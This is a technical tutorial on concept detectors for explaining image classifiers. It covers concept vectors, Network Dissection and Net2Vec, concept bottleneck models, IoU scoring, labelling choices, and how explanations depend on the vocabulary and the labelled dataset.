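# Explaining model decisions by locating named concepts in the input

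## What a concept detector is and what it can explain

A concept detector is an auxiliary machine-learning model that outputs whether a feature with a human name, such as "beak" or "striped", appears in an input. Many also output where it appears. Researchers use these detectors in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain neural networks in terms people can follow. The model whose decision needs explaining is called the main model. It is typically an image classifier, which gives an image a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe. The useful concepts here are those people can use to label an input or a patch of it: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and whole scenes.

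*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph that a scene classifier labels "topiary garden". One way to explain the label is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is brightest over the parts of the image that raised the "topiary garden" score most. Another is to split the same evidence into named concepts, each with a share of the score and its own heatmap. "Hedge" accounts for 20.99% of the score and "palm" for 7.57%, while "tail", "brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower" account for between 3% and 7% each. The remaining 45.97% is a residual, evidence that none of the chosen concepts covers. "Tail" and "sheep" may appear because gardeners clip hedges into animal shapes, but this is a guess, and the detectors may simply have been wrong.

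### Where and what

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's decision, but viewers have to work out what the network recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. The researchers then traced the score back through separate internal channels of the network and named each channel by looking at images that it responds to. "Red spot" and "black eyes" fell on the head and "dots" on the torso. The dotted texture contributed most, which few people would have guessed from the heatmap.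 The researchers add that heatmaps for birds almost always point to the head or upper body, whatever the species.

Named concepts can also explain a network's mistake. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image of an astronaut on the moon that a network classified as a shovel. The method attributes the error mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". Photographs of shovels often contain dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow from a driveway, and the network's training data probably contained no spacesuits. In both of these studies, people named the patterns after the method had extracted them from the network. To build a concept detector, people first name a concept, then gather labelled examples of it and train the detector on them.

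Heatmaps also have a reliability problem. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which heatmaps from networks with random weights looked much like those from trained networks. Naming a region does not fix this, so named concepts need their own checks.

### From activations to a concept vector

A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Most work on concept detectors uses convolutional networks, in which these numbers form a grid. For example, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so its top-left cell corresponds to the top-left patch of 32 by 32 pixels, although the numbers in the cell also depend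 on the patch's surroundings. Each of the 512 numbers in a cell comes from a different unit of the network, and one unit's numbers across all 49 cells form an activation map. Stretched to the size of the image, the map roughly shows where the unit responds. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) notes that vision transformers, a newer design, break the direct tie between units and places in the image on which nearly all methods for locating concepts rely.

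The simplest detector multiplies each activation in a cell by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

presence score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations in the cell, w the list of weights, b an offset and σ the logistic function, which squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the score is high in cells where people marked the concept and low elsewhere. Computing the score in all 49 cells gives a concept map. Since w has as many entries as a, it is also a direction in the space of possible activations, called the concept vector. Moving the activations in this direction raises the presence score.

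Zhou and colleagues trained one such detector for each of 660 objects and parts. Kim and colleagues obtained their vectors from whole images. They collected activations for photographs of a concept, such as striped things, and for random photographs, fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This method needs no marked pixels, but because the classifier uses the whole layer at once, locating the concept in an image requires a further step.

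The detector is kept this simple because a large network on top of the activations could learn to compute the concept itself, and its success would then reveal more about the detector than about the main model. Schwalbe therefore makes simplicity part of the definition and asks for models that add little complexity of their own.

The percentages for the topiary garden come from the same linear arithmetic. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum too: it averages the activations over the grid and multiplies the average by a class vector. Zhou and colleagues rewrote that class vector as a sum of concept vectors with positive coefficients, plus a leftover:

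class vector = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where each q is a concept vector, each s its coefficient and r the leftover. Multiplying both sides by the averaged activations splits the class score into one term per concept and a residual term (the network's constant offset stands apart). Averaging is linear as well, so every term has its own map, and all the maps together, the residual's included, add up to the original heatmap.

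### Two places to attach a detector

A detector can take its input from the main model's activations, as above, or from the raw image. The 2023 survey *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* describes both approaches in work that links networks to an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite built small classifiers that map a network's activations to concepts in an ontology.

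*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the raw image. A language model that accepts images proposes names for what the picture contains, and SAM 3, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, marks the pixels for each name. These steps don't involve the main model, so their result is the same for any classifier. An inpainting model then paints over one concept at a time, and the main model scores each edited image. A concept's contribution score is the resulting drop in the score of the original class. The procedure doesn't use the main model's internals, so it also works on a commercial service that returns only scores.

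Where a detector is attached limits what a detection can prove. A detector on the raw image may accurately find features that the main model does not detect. A linear detector that succeeds on a layer's activations shows that the information is available at that layer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the concept or encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or there may have been too few labelled examples.

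### Three claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a network labels a photograph "macaw", and the explanation consists of the word "beak" and an outline around the beak. A reader could infer that the photograph shows a beak, that the network represents beaks, and that the network chose "macaw" because of the beak. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Detector on the activations | Detector on the raw input |
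|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is in the input | Agreement with human labels on inputs kept out of training | Can supply it | Can supply it |
| The main model represents the feature | A simple detector recovers it from the activations, and does so better than control detectors | Can supply it | Cannot supply it |
| The main model used the feature | The output changes when someone changes the feature or its representation | Needs a further experiment | Needs a further experiment |

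The controls in the second row matter because a linear classifier always returns a concept vector, even, as Kim and colleagues warn, for a randomly chosen set of images. They retrain theirs many times, typically 500, against different random photographs to check whether the results are consistent. A consistent vector can still be misnamed. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, found that their "sideburns" detector for a network that classified faces as male or female located beards in general.

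In macaw images, a concept can be present without much affecting the classifier's score. When Russo and colleagues pooled their removal experiments for this class, "beak" and "eye" had very small average effects on the score, while "plumage" and "parrot" had very large ones. The large effect of "parrot" is expected, since removing the parrot removes the bird. The small effect of "beak" is more informative, because a person would probably name the beak early on. But it shows only that the classifier can do without the beak when the rest of the bird is visible. The beak might matter more in a photograph that hides the feathers.

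The shovel error is the opposite case. If Fel and colleagues are right about "ski pants", the network represented that concept and used it on a picture that contains no ski pants. A detector that was perfectly accurate about the image would not have reported the concept that explains the decision.

The usual measure for the first claim, where it concerns position, is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that the prediction and the human annotation share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Say a detector marks 40 pixels as "beak", the annotator's concept mask has 60, and 30 pixels are in both. The union is 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 pixels, and the IoU is 30/70, or 0.43. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. In this example, a quarter of the predicted pixels are wrong and the detector missed half of the beak, and both errors lower the IoU.

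Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used IoU to look for detectors that had formed inside networks without anyone training them. They treated each unit's activation map as a prediction, compared it with masks for many concepts, and counted the unit as a detector if its IoU over the whole dataset exceeded 0.04. This threshold is so low that four shared pixels would be enough in the beak example (4/96). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass even in the most interpretable network tested, and that the best examples shown reach about 0.30. The scores are low partly because Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations as its marked region, so no unit could overlap much with a concept that fills a large part of many images. Better masks would not answer the paper's second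 objection, that a match between a unit and a concept doesn't show whether the unit contributes to the prediction. Finding out would take an experiment such as removing the unit.

### Added detectors and concept bottleneck models

The detectors described so far are added to a finished model, and overwriting their output doesn't change the model's decision. A concept bottleneck model instead bases its decision on the concept scores. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built classifiers of the form f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into a list of concept scores and f computes the decision from that list alone. For knee x-rays, the list has ten entries, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f outputs the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who decides that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that entry and see the resulting grade.

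The restriction reduced accuracy little or not at all in their tests. On the x-rays, which carry one of four grades, the best bottleneck models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, the best version misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The difference was larger for the concepts, where the same bottleneck model got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong and linear detectors on an ordinary network's activations got 9.3% wrong. An ordinary bird classifier apparently holds some of these attributes in a form that is hard to extract, or does not hold them at all, which makes it harder to add accurate detectors later.

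*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which uses melanoma diagnosis from skin lesion images as its example, distinguishes two ways to intervene. A user can correct the predicted concept or edit the raw image so that the concept appears or disappears. Either can change a bottleneck model's decision, but only editing the image can change the decision of a model with an added detector.

A bottleneck model uses its concept scores by construction, but the score labelled "bone spur" may not represent only bone spurs. The second stage often receives graded scores instead of a yes or no, and the difference between 0.81 and 0.87 can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this leakage. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage undermines the meaning of the concepts and the effect of corrections. The paper also lists the need to label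 every training image as a weakness. The basic design also doesn't show where a concept appears, because it produces one score per concept for the whole image.

Converting an existing network falls between the two designs. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that take a network trained without concepts and turn one of its layers into a bottleneck. This avoids training from scratch, but the explanation then applies to the converted model, not to the original network, which still makes decisions as it did before if it stays in use.

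### A short history

Models that decide using named attributes are older than any of these methods. Koh and colleagues trace them to two 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. The search for concepts inside trained networks took its current form in 2017, when Bau and colleagues matched single units with labelled concepts. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi showed in *Net2Vec* that weighted combinations of units usually detect a concept better than the best single unit. The same year, Kim and colleagues presented TCAV, first posted in 2017, which tests how sensitive a class score is to a concept vector. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced their bottleneck models, and Lucieri and colleagues introduced Concept Localization Maps, which added positions to concept vectors. Later work uses vision-language models, which learn from images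 paired with text and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Russo and colleagues cite CLIP-Dissect (2023), which names single neurons by comparing them with text, and the later systems WWW (2024) and CE-FAM (2025). All three need access to the main model's activations and a fixed list of concepts, while OCCAM (2026) needs neither.

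## Choosing the concepts and labelling examples

An explanation can only include names from a list, or vocabulary, that someone chose beforehand. Zhou and colleagues had 660 names available for the topiary garden, and nearly half of the score was still left in the residual. The vocabulary can come from experts, a labelled dataset, or a language model.

### Sources of a vocabulary

Koh and colleagues' ten findings for knee x-rays are ones a radiologist would list and can check on the image. Such lists leave out features that affect the network's decisions but don't matter to specialists. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which traces how a vision transformer links its internal features, found that "graffiti" counted towards "freight car" and that "bird feeder" counted towards "hummingbird", though an ornithologist would be unlikely to list the feeder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic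 Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that detectors trained on labelled examples can only find concepts that researchers were already looking for.

Using a dataset that already has concept labels avoids most of the labelling work. Few such datasets exist, however, and Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that researchers have chosen datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels. The concept vocabulary then lacks whatever the original annotators had no reason to label.

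Language models can propose concepts for any class within seconds, and a vision-language model can discard those that don't fit the image, though imperfectly. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) cites a published example in which the concept "long tail with white stripes" accompanies a photograph where the bird's tail is hidden. Language models also propose what people usually write about a class, so they will probably miss coincidental patterns in the training photographs, as an expert would.

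People often prune the list afterwards, and the right way to prune depends on the purpose. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people, and separately GPT-3.5-turbo, to flag spurious concepts. The instructions to the language model define these as concepts that are not physical attributes of the object and that may go with the class only because of dataset bias. Removing them makes sense when building a better model, which should unlearn them, but it would be a mistake when explaining an existing model, because a concept like "bird feeder" may be the true reason for the decision.

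A simple way to test how much a vocabulary covers is to train a classifier on the human concept labels alone, without the images. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* for the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used. The best classifier chose the correct species from 200 for 37.5% of the birds, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but they evidently omit much of what identifies a species.

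### The Broden dataset

Most work on concepts in image classifiers uses Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection from four older collections. It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi count 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some names belong to more than one category.

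Only some of Broden's concepts have masks. Fong and Vedaldi dropped 8 scenes that had no validation examples, which left 1,189 concepts. The remaining 460 scenes and all 47 textures, including "striped", have labels for whole images only, so 682 concepts were left for training detectors on marked pixels.

### Label formats

Schwalbe lists the formats that researchers have used. The work per image generally grows from the top of this table to the bottom.

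| Format | What the annotator does | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Presence label | Answers yes or no for the whole image | Training and checking a detector for the whole image, but not checking its position |
| Point | Clicks on the centre of the concept | Predicting centre points, and checking whether a concept map peaks near the right place |
| Box | Draws a rectangle around the concept | Checking rough position and size, though the rectangle includes some background |
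| Mask | Traces the outline | Training on single cells of the activation grid, and measuring IoU pixel by pixel |

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compared the two ends of this range, presence labels and masks, on 148 Broden objects. For each object, they trained linear detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier's activations, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Detectors trained on presence labels classified 82.9% of new images correctly and those trained on masks 63.3%, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers then replaced the background of each test image with a random one, and accuracy fell to 55.1% for the presence-trained detectors and 59.0% for the mask-trained ones. The edited images' unnatural look may explain some of the drop, but the presence-trained detectors had apparently learned mostly background.

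Detectors trained on masks were also slightly better at locating concepts. On average, 23.1% of their positive evidence for a concept lay inside its mask, compared with 16.1% for detectors trained on presence labels. A hundred images per concept are probably too few for either type of label.

### Labels per image and labels copied from the class

The bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' tests come from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 images. For each image, one crowdworker recorded which of 312 attributes the bird showed, with a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote for each species. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) gives the example that if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". Koh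 and colleagues kept only the 112 attributes that the vote assigned to at least ten species.

Copying labels evens out some of the crowdworkers' mistakes and can greatly reduce the work of labelling. Labelling each species from a field guide takes 200 × 112 = 22,400 judgements, while labelling every image takes about 1.3 million. But the copied label is often wrong for a particular photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the copied and original labels agree on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on 84% when they kept only the labels the crowdworkers were most certain about. A species label for leg colour also applies to photographs that hide the legs, and the vote erases differences between males and females. The original labels contain errors too. Some crowdworkers described a bird's tail when only its head was visible, and *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal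 Analysis* (2020) found that the surroundings in a photograph often misled them.

These figures cast doubt on the concept accuracies that Koh and colleagues reported. Their bottleneck model got 3.1% of bird attributes wrong when measured against copied labels. A detector that identified only what each photograph shows would differ from those labels far more often, perhaps in 18% of cases, or somewhat fewer if many of the differences are crowdworkers' errors. To match 97% of the copied labels, a detector has to recognise the species and fill in its usual attributes. Saralajew and colleagues also found that detectors trained on copied labels tended to place wings and tails at the bird's head.

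Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, got a more favourable result on the same birds. They trained several bottleneck models separately, then combined the concept detectors of one with the final classifier of another. Accuracy fell by only 0.49 percentage points on average, so the detectors' scores evidently mean much the same thing in every model. However, this doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. The final classifiers identified at least 98.2% of species from the human labels alone, which is plausible only if each image's labels were copied from its species. Detectors trained on the same copied labels can agree because they have all learned the same shortcut.

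### One model, two datasets, different explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled dataset. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. They did this with three methods.

The simplest method fits a weighted sum of the human concept labels to the network's predictions and favours sums with few terms. For "hockey arena", the concepts selected using ADE20k's labels were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while those selected using Pascal's were "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", the top concepts from Pascal included "dog". Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

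With Network Dissection, 123 units passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both datasets, and 69 of them received unrelated names from the two. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and a "horse" detector using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 passed the threshold for both names, so units that respond to both concepts explain few of the mismatches.

The third test used concept vectors for 32 concepts that are reasonably common in the two datasets. Each vector worked well on its own dataset, with an average AUC (the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached 0.267. The researchers suspect that differences between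 the photographs are the cause. Pascal's bedroom photographs mostly show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A "bed" vector trained on Pascal could easily respond to blankets and cats.

These results mean that a claim such as "the network associates corn fields with dogs" depends on Pascal as well as on the network. They don't show which explanation is right, if either is. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a labelled dataset that resembles the network's training data. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) includes a related check in its method, which splits the images into two separate sets and measures whether the same explanations are the most frequent in both. Longer explanations tended to agree less, partly because the measure treats two explanations that differ by one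 concept as completely different.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the prediction "bedroom" by the concept "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that "bed" should then be easier to learn than "bedroom". They trained linear detectors for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18 and scored them by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it. They normalised the scores so that they could compare rare and common concepts.

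The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The researchers also examined the five concepts with the highest weights in Zhou and colleagues' method for each of ten scene classes. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8%, "countertop" 12.6%, "bathtub" 11.1% and "screen door" 9.6%.

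The comparison is slightly unfair to the concepts, because a whole network was trained on the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear detector, sometimes trained on little more than ten positive images. A network can also use a feature that it detects unreliably, if the feature helps on average. The finding is therefore weak evidence that networks don't use these concepts. It gives more reason to distrust the detectors, because an explanation that names "screen door" will often be wrong about whether the image contains one. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

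### How many concepts people can handle

For the third part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant got either a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images per scene and no concepts. Most participants saw ten photographs. Those with a list ticked the concepts present in each photograph, and the interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible scenes. The researchers counted the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. They used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the network's actual answer.

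| Explanation shown | Present concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With more concepts, participants took longer and missed more of them, but their predictions hardly changed. The advantage over plain examples was at most 4.8 points, which is small given the standard deviation of 22 to 30 points in individual results. Participants then saw how explanations become more accurate as they get longer, and chose their preferred length: 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

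Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes from participants' preferences, since nobody had to work with a longer list, and recognition was already getting worse between 8 and 16 concepts. Concept detectors would also spare people from ticking the concepts themselves, which was the hard part of the task. The recognition result may matter more for labelling, because crowdworkers from the same marketplace labelled CUB, which has 312 attributes, and the participants in this study missed more than a quarter of the concepts on a list of eight.

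A shorter list of concepts can be as faithful as a longer one. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested methods that extract unlabelled concepts from a network. Four of them, including CRAFT, improved little or got worse on at least one measure as the number of concepts grew. Two others, MCD and HU-MCD, improved steadily and then levelled off, which gives a natural place to stop adding concepts.

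### Labels that always occur together

Suppose someone wants to train a "beak" detector on 1,000 photographs with presence labels. The table gives invented counts for two possible collections.

| "Beak" label | "Wing" label | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 350 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 50 |
| No | No | 600 | 550 |

In collection A, a detector that responds only to wings makes no mistakes about beaks. The labels don't distinguish the two features, so the detector will learn whichever is easier to extract, and test images from the same collection won't reveal the error. In collection B, the wing detector gets 100 photographs wrong, and these errors push training towards detecting beaks. The wing detector's overall accuracy of 90% would still look respectable, but it fails on every photograph in the two middle rows.

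Furby and colleagues showed the same effect with pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts were the individual cards. When the cards came in many combinations, between 70% and 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts lay on the correct card. In another version, every hand of the same type contained the same three cards. The two of hearts and the four of hearts, for example, always appeared together. In this version, the evidence for most concepts was spread over the wrong cards. Two exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands. Accuracy was above 99.9% in both versions, so it did not reveal the problem.

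Correlated labels can raise measured concept accuracy. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) used coloured digits and increased how often colour and number agreed. Concept accuracy rose because the model could infer the number from the colour. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), all odd digits were green in training but all even digits were green in the test, and every model's concept predictions failed.

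Detectors also exploit the weaker links in real photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a "horse" detector, collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly labelled "horse", and used those images as the positive examples for a second detector. They did this for all 148 objects. Although trained without any real examples of their concept, the second detectors were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first. Some of the wrongly labelled images may contain things that resemble the object, as a cow resembles a horse, so background may not explain all of the 74%.

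Masks can supply negative examples when the collection can't change. Even if every bird photograph contains both a beak and a wing, the two parts lie in different cells of the grid, so the cells over the wing count as examples of "not beak".

### What to record

Several choices are invisible in the finished explanation, and a reader needs them to judge it:

- **The vocabulary:** where the names came from, which ones someone removed and why, and a written definition of each. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that words such as "large" or "damaged" can change their meaning with the task.
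- **The labelled dataset:** how closely it resembles the main model's training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest retraining the model's last layer on the labelled images to imitate its original predictions. The copy agreed with the scene classifier on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal.
- **The labels:** their format, who made them, the number of positive examples per concept, and whether the labels describe the image or its class.
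- **Doubtful cases:** how the labels treat features that are hidden or uncertain. In CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, a program extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports and marked some findings as uncertain. Furby and colleagues counted these as present and missing entries as absent.
- **Co-occurrence:** a table like the one for "beak" and "wing" for each pair of concepts that often appear together, with the detector's accuracy in each row.

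## Training a detector from labelled positions

Training a detector means finding a simple formula that turns the main model's activations into a map resembling the concept mask. The main model's weights stay frozen, because changing them would mean explaining a different model. Freezing also saves computation, because each labelled image passes through the network only once and every detector can reuse the stored activations.

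### A single filter

The simplest formula uses one unit and needs no training. Bau and colleagues used it to make their maps for Network Dissection. Units in a convolutional layer are also called filters, because each applies one filter across the whole image. For each filter, they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations over all Broden images exceeded. They then filled in the values between grid cells by bilinear interpolation and marked every pixel above the threshold. They named each filter after the concept whose masks it matched best.

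People found these names fairly convincing. The researchers showed raters 15 images per filter, highlighted the regions of strongest activation, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The test used only filters that earlier raters had found interpretable (194 of 256 in the last layer), and only their strongest responses.

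Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of filters would match concepts as well as the individual filters do. They replaced the 256 filters of the last layer with 256 random mixtures that together carried the same information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. A mixture chosen for a particular concept could still match it better than any single filter.

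### A weighted sum of filters

Fong and Vedaldi tested such mixtures in Net2Vec. They kept the thresholds and learned one weight per filter for each concept:

presence score = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ)

Here z is 1 for a filter whose activation at this location exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function. A location counts as part of the concept if its score is above 0.5.

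Suppose a layer has three filters with learned weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. At a location where filters one and three are active, the sum is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the score is σ(2.5) = 0.92. If filter two is also active, the sum drops to 1.5 and the score to 0.82. If only filter two is active, the score is σ(−1) = 0.27, so the location counts as background. Setting all weights but one to zero gives the single-filter detector.

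The thresholds leave each filter active at only 0.5% of locations, so on average only about 1.3 of AlexNet's 256 filters contribute to the sum at any one location. Where no filter is active, the sum is 0 and the score is exactly 0.5, which has to count as background because the formula has no offset.

Fong and Vedaldi trained a detector for each of the 682 Broden concepts that have masks, using only images that contain the concept. A "dog" detector therefore learns to separate dogs from their surroundings in photographs of dogs, and training never penalises it for marking something in a photograph without a dog. Anyone using such a detector to decide whether a concept is present has to measure its false alarms separately.

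### Making rare pixels count

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the map differs from the mask. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds −log(m) for each concept pixel with score m and −log(1 − m) for each background pixel. Most concepts cover little of the image, so an unweighted loss mostly measures accuracy on the background. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a detector that marks nothing still classifies 95% of them correctly.

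Net2Vec corrects for this with a weight α, which is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers:

loss = −average over pixels of [α · y · log(m) + (1 − α) · (1 − y) · log(1 − m)]

where y is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, α is 0.95, and background pixels get a weight of 0.05. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the 500 concept pixels then have a total weight of 500 × 0.95 = 475, and the 9,500 background pixels also have 9,500 × 0.05 = 475.

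This is the standard form of the loss. Fong and Vedaldi print it without the logarithms, and later researchers have interpreted this in different ways. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) describes the loss as ordinary weighted cross-entropy. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) treats the version without logarithms as correct and uses it.

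Without the logarithm, a detector that starts out confidently wrong may hardly learn at all. Suppose a concept pixel has a score of 0.01. Leaving α aside, the gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the weighted sum upwards, has a size of 0.99 with the logarithm and 0.0099 without it. Mikriukov and colleagues saw many failures of this kind when they trained a separate detector for each image. In one layer of DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs, training failed for 96.6% of images when all weights started at 1, but for only 1.2% when they started at 0. Starting at 0 gives every pixel a score of 0.5, where the gradient without the logarithm is largest.

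Weighting the classes equally also makes the predicted masks too large, which lowers IoU sharply. With α at 0.95, the loss for missing a concept pixel is 19 times the loss for wrongly marking a background pixel, so the detector minimises its expected loss by marking any pixel with more than a 5% chance of belonging to the concept. Schwalbe points out that Net2Vec's average score for object parts was below 0.05, which a detector could reach by marking every pixel in every image. The oversized masks may help explain this low score.

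### Set IoU

Fong and Vedaldi scored their detectors with set IoU, which pools the pixels of many images before dividing:

set IoU = (shared pixels, summed over images) / (pixels in the union, summed over images)

Set IoU gives large instances more weight because it pools pixels across images. Suppose a detector finds a dog in close-up almost perfectly, with 900 shared pixels and a union of 1,000, but mostly misses a distant dog, with 10 shared pixels and a union of 100. The average of the two IoUs is 0.50, while set IoU is 910/1,100, or 0.83. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also looked at single images and found that the best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of 0 on many of them, often because no activation passed the threshold.

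Small concepts are also harder to score well on. If a detector's mask extends two pixels too far on every side, a square object 40 pixels wide gets an IoU of 1,600/1,936, or 0.83. With the same error, a square object 8 pixels wide gets 64/144, or 0.44.

The score also depends on which images go into the sums. Fong and Vedaldi pooled only images that contain the concept. Bau and colleagues included every image with at least one label of the same category, so a "dog" filter that was active on a photograph of a sofa scored lower. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

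### How many filters a concept needs

Learned weighted combinations of filters usually beat the best single filter. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, they did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last. For some colours, they scored up to four times as high.

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters are necessary by keeping only those with the largest weights in the last layer, retraining, and repeating this with different numbers of filters. For marking pixels, materials and parts did best with 8 filters, objects with 16 and colours with 128. Adding more filters worsened the results for materials and parts, which the researchers attributed to less stable training. For deciding whether a whole image contains the concept, scenes needed about 15 filters, and results for most other kinds of concept levelled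 off by 50.

In the last layer, the single filter did better in a quarter of cases, usually when the concept had only 10 to 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. With so few examples, 256 weights can overfit the training set. Choosing one filter makes overfitting much less likely, so it is a sensible fallback for rare concepts.

Filters also respond to more than one concept. Filter 66 in AlexNet's last layer, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it can have a large weight in a "horse" detector without being specific to horses.

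The type of label used in training affects what a concept vector represents. The vectors nearest to "dog" were "cat" (cosine similarity 0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when trained on masks, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when trained on whole-image labels. Training on masks teaches the detector to separate a dog from the rest of the picture, so the vectors for other animals end up close to the one for "dog". Training on whole-image labels also teaches the detector to respond to anything that tends to appear with a dog, including its parts.

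### Later changes to the loss and the threshold

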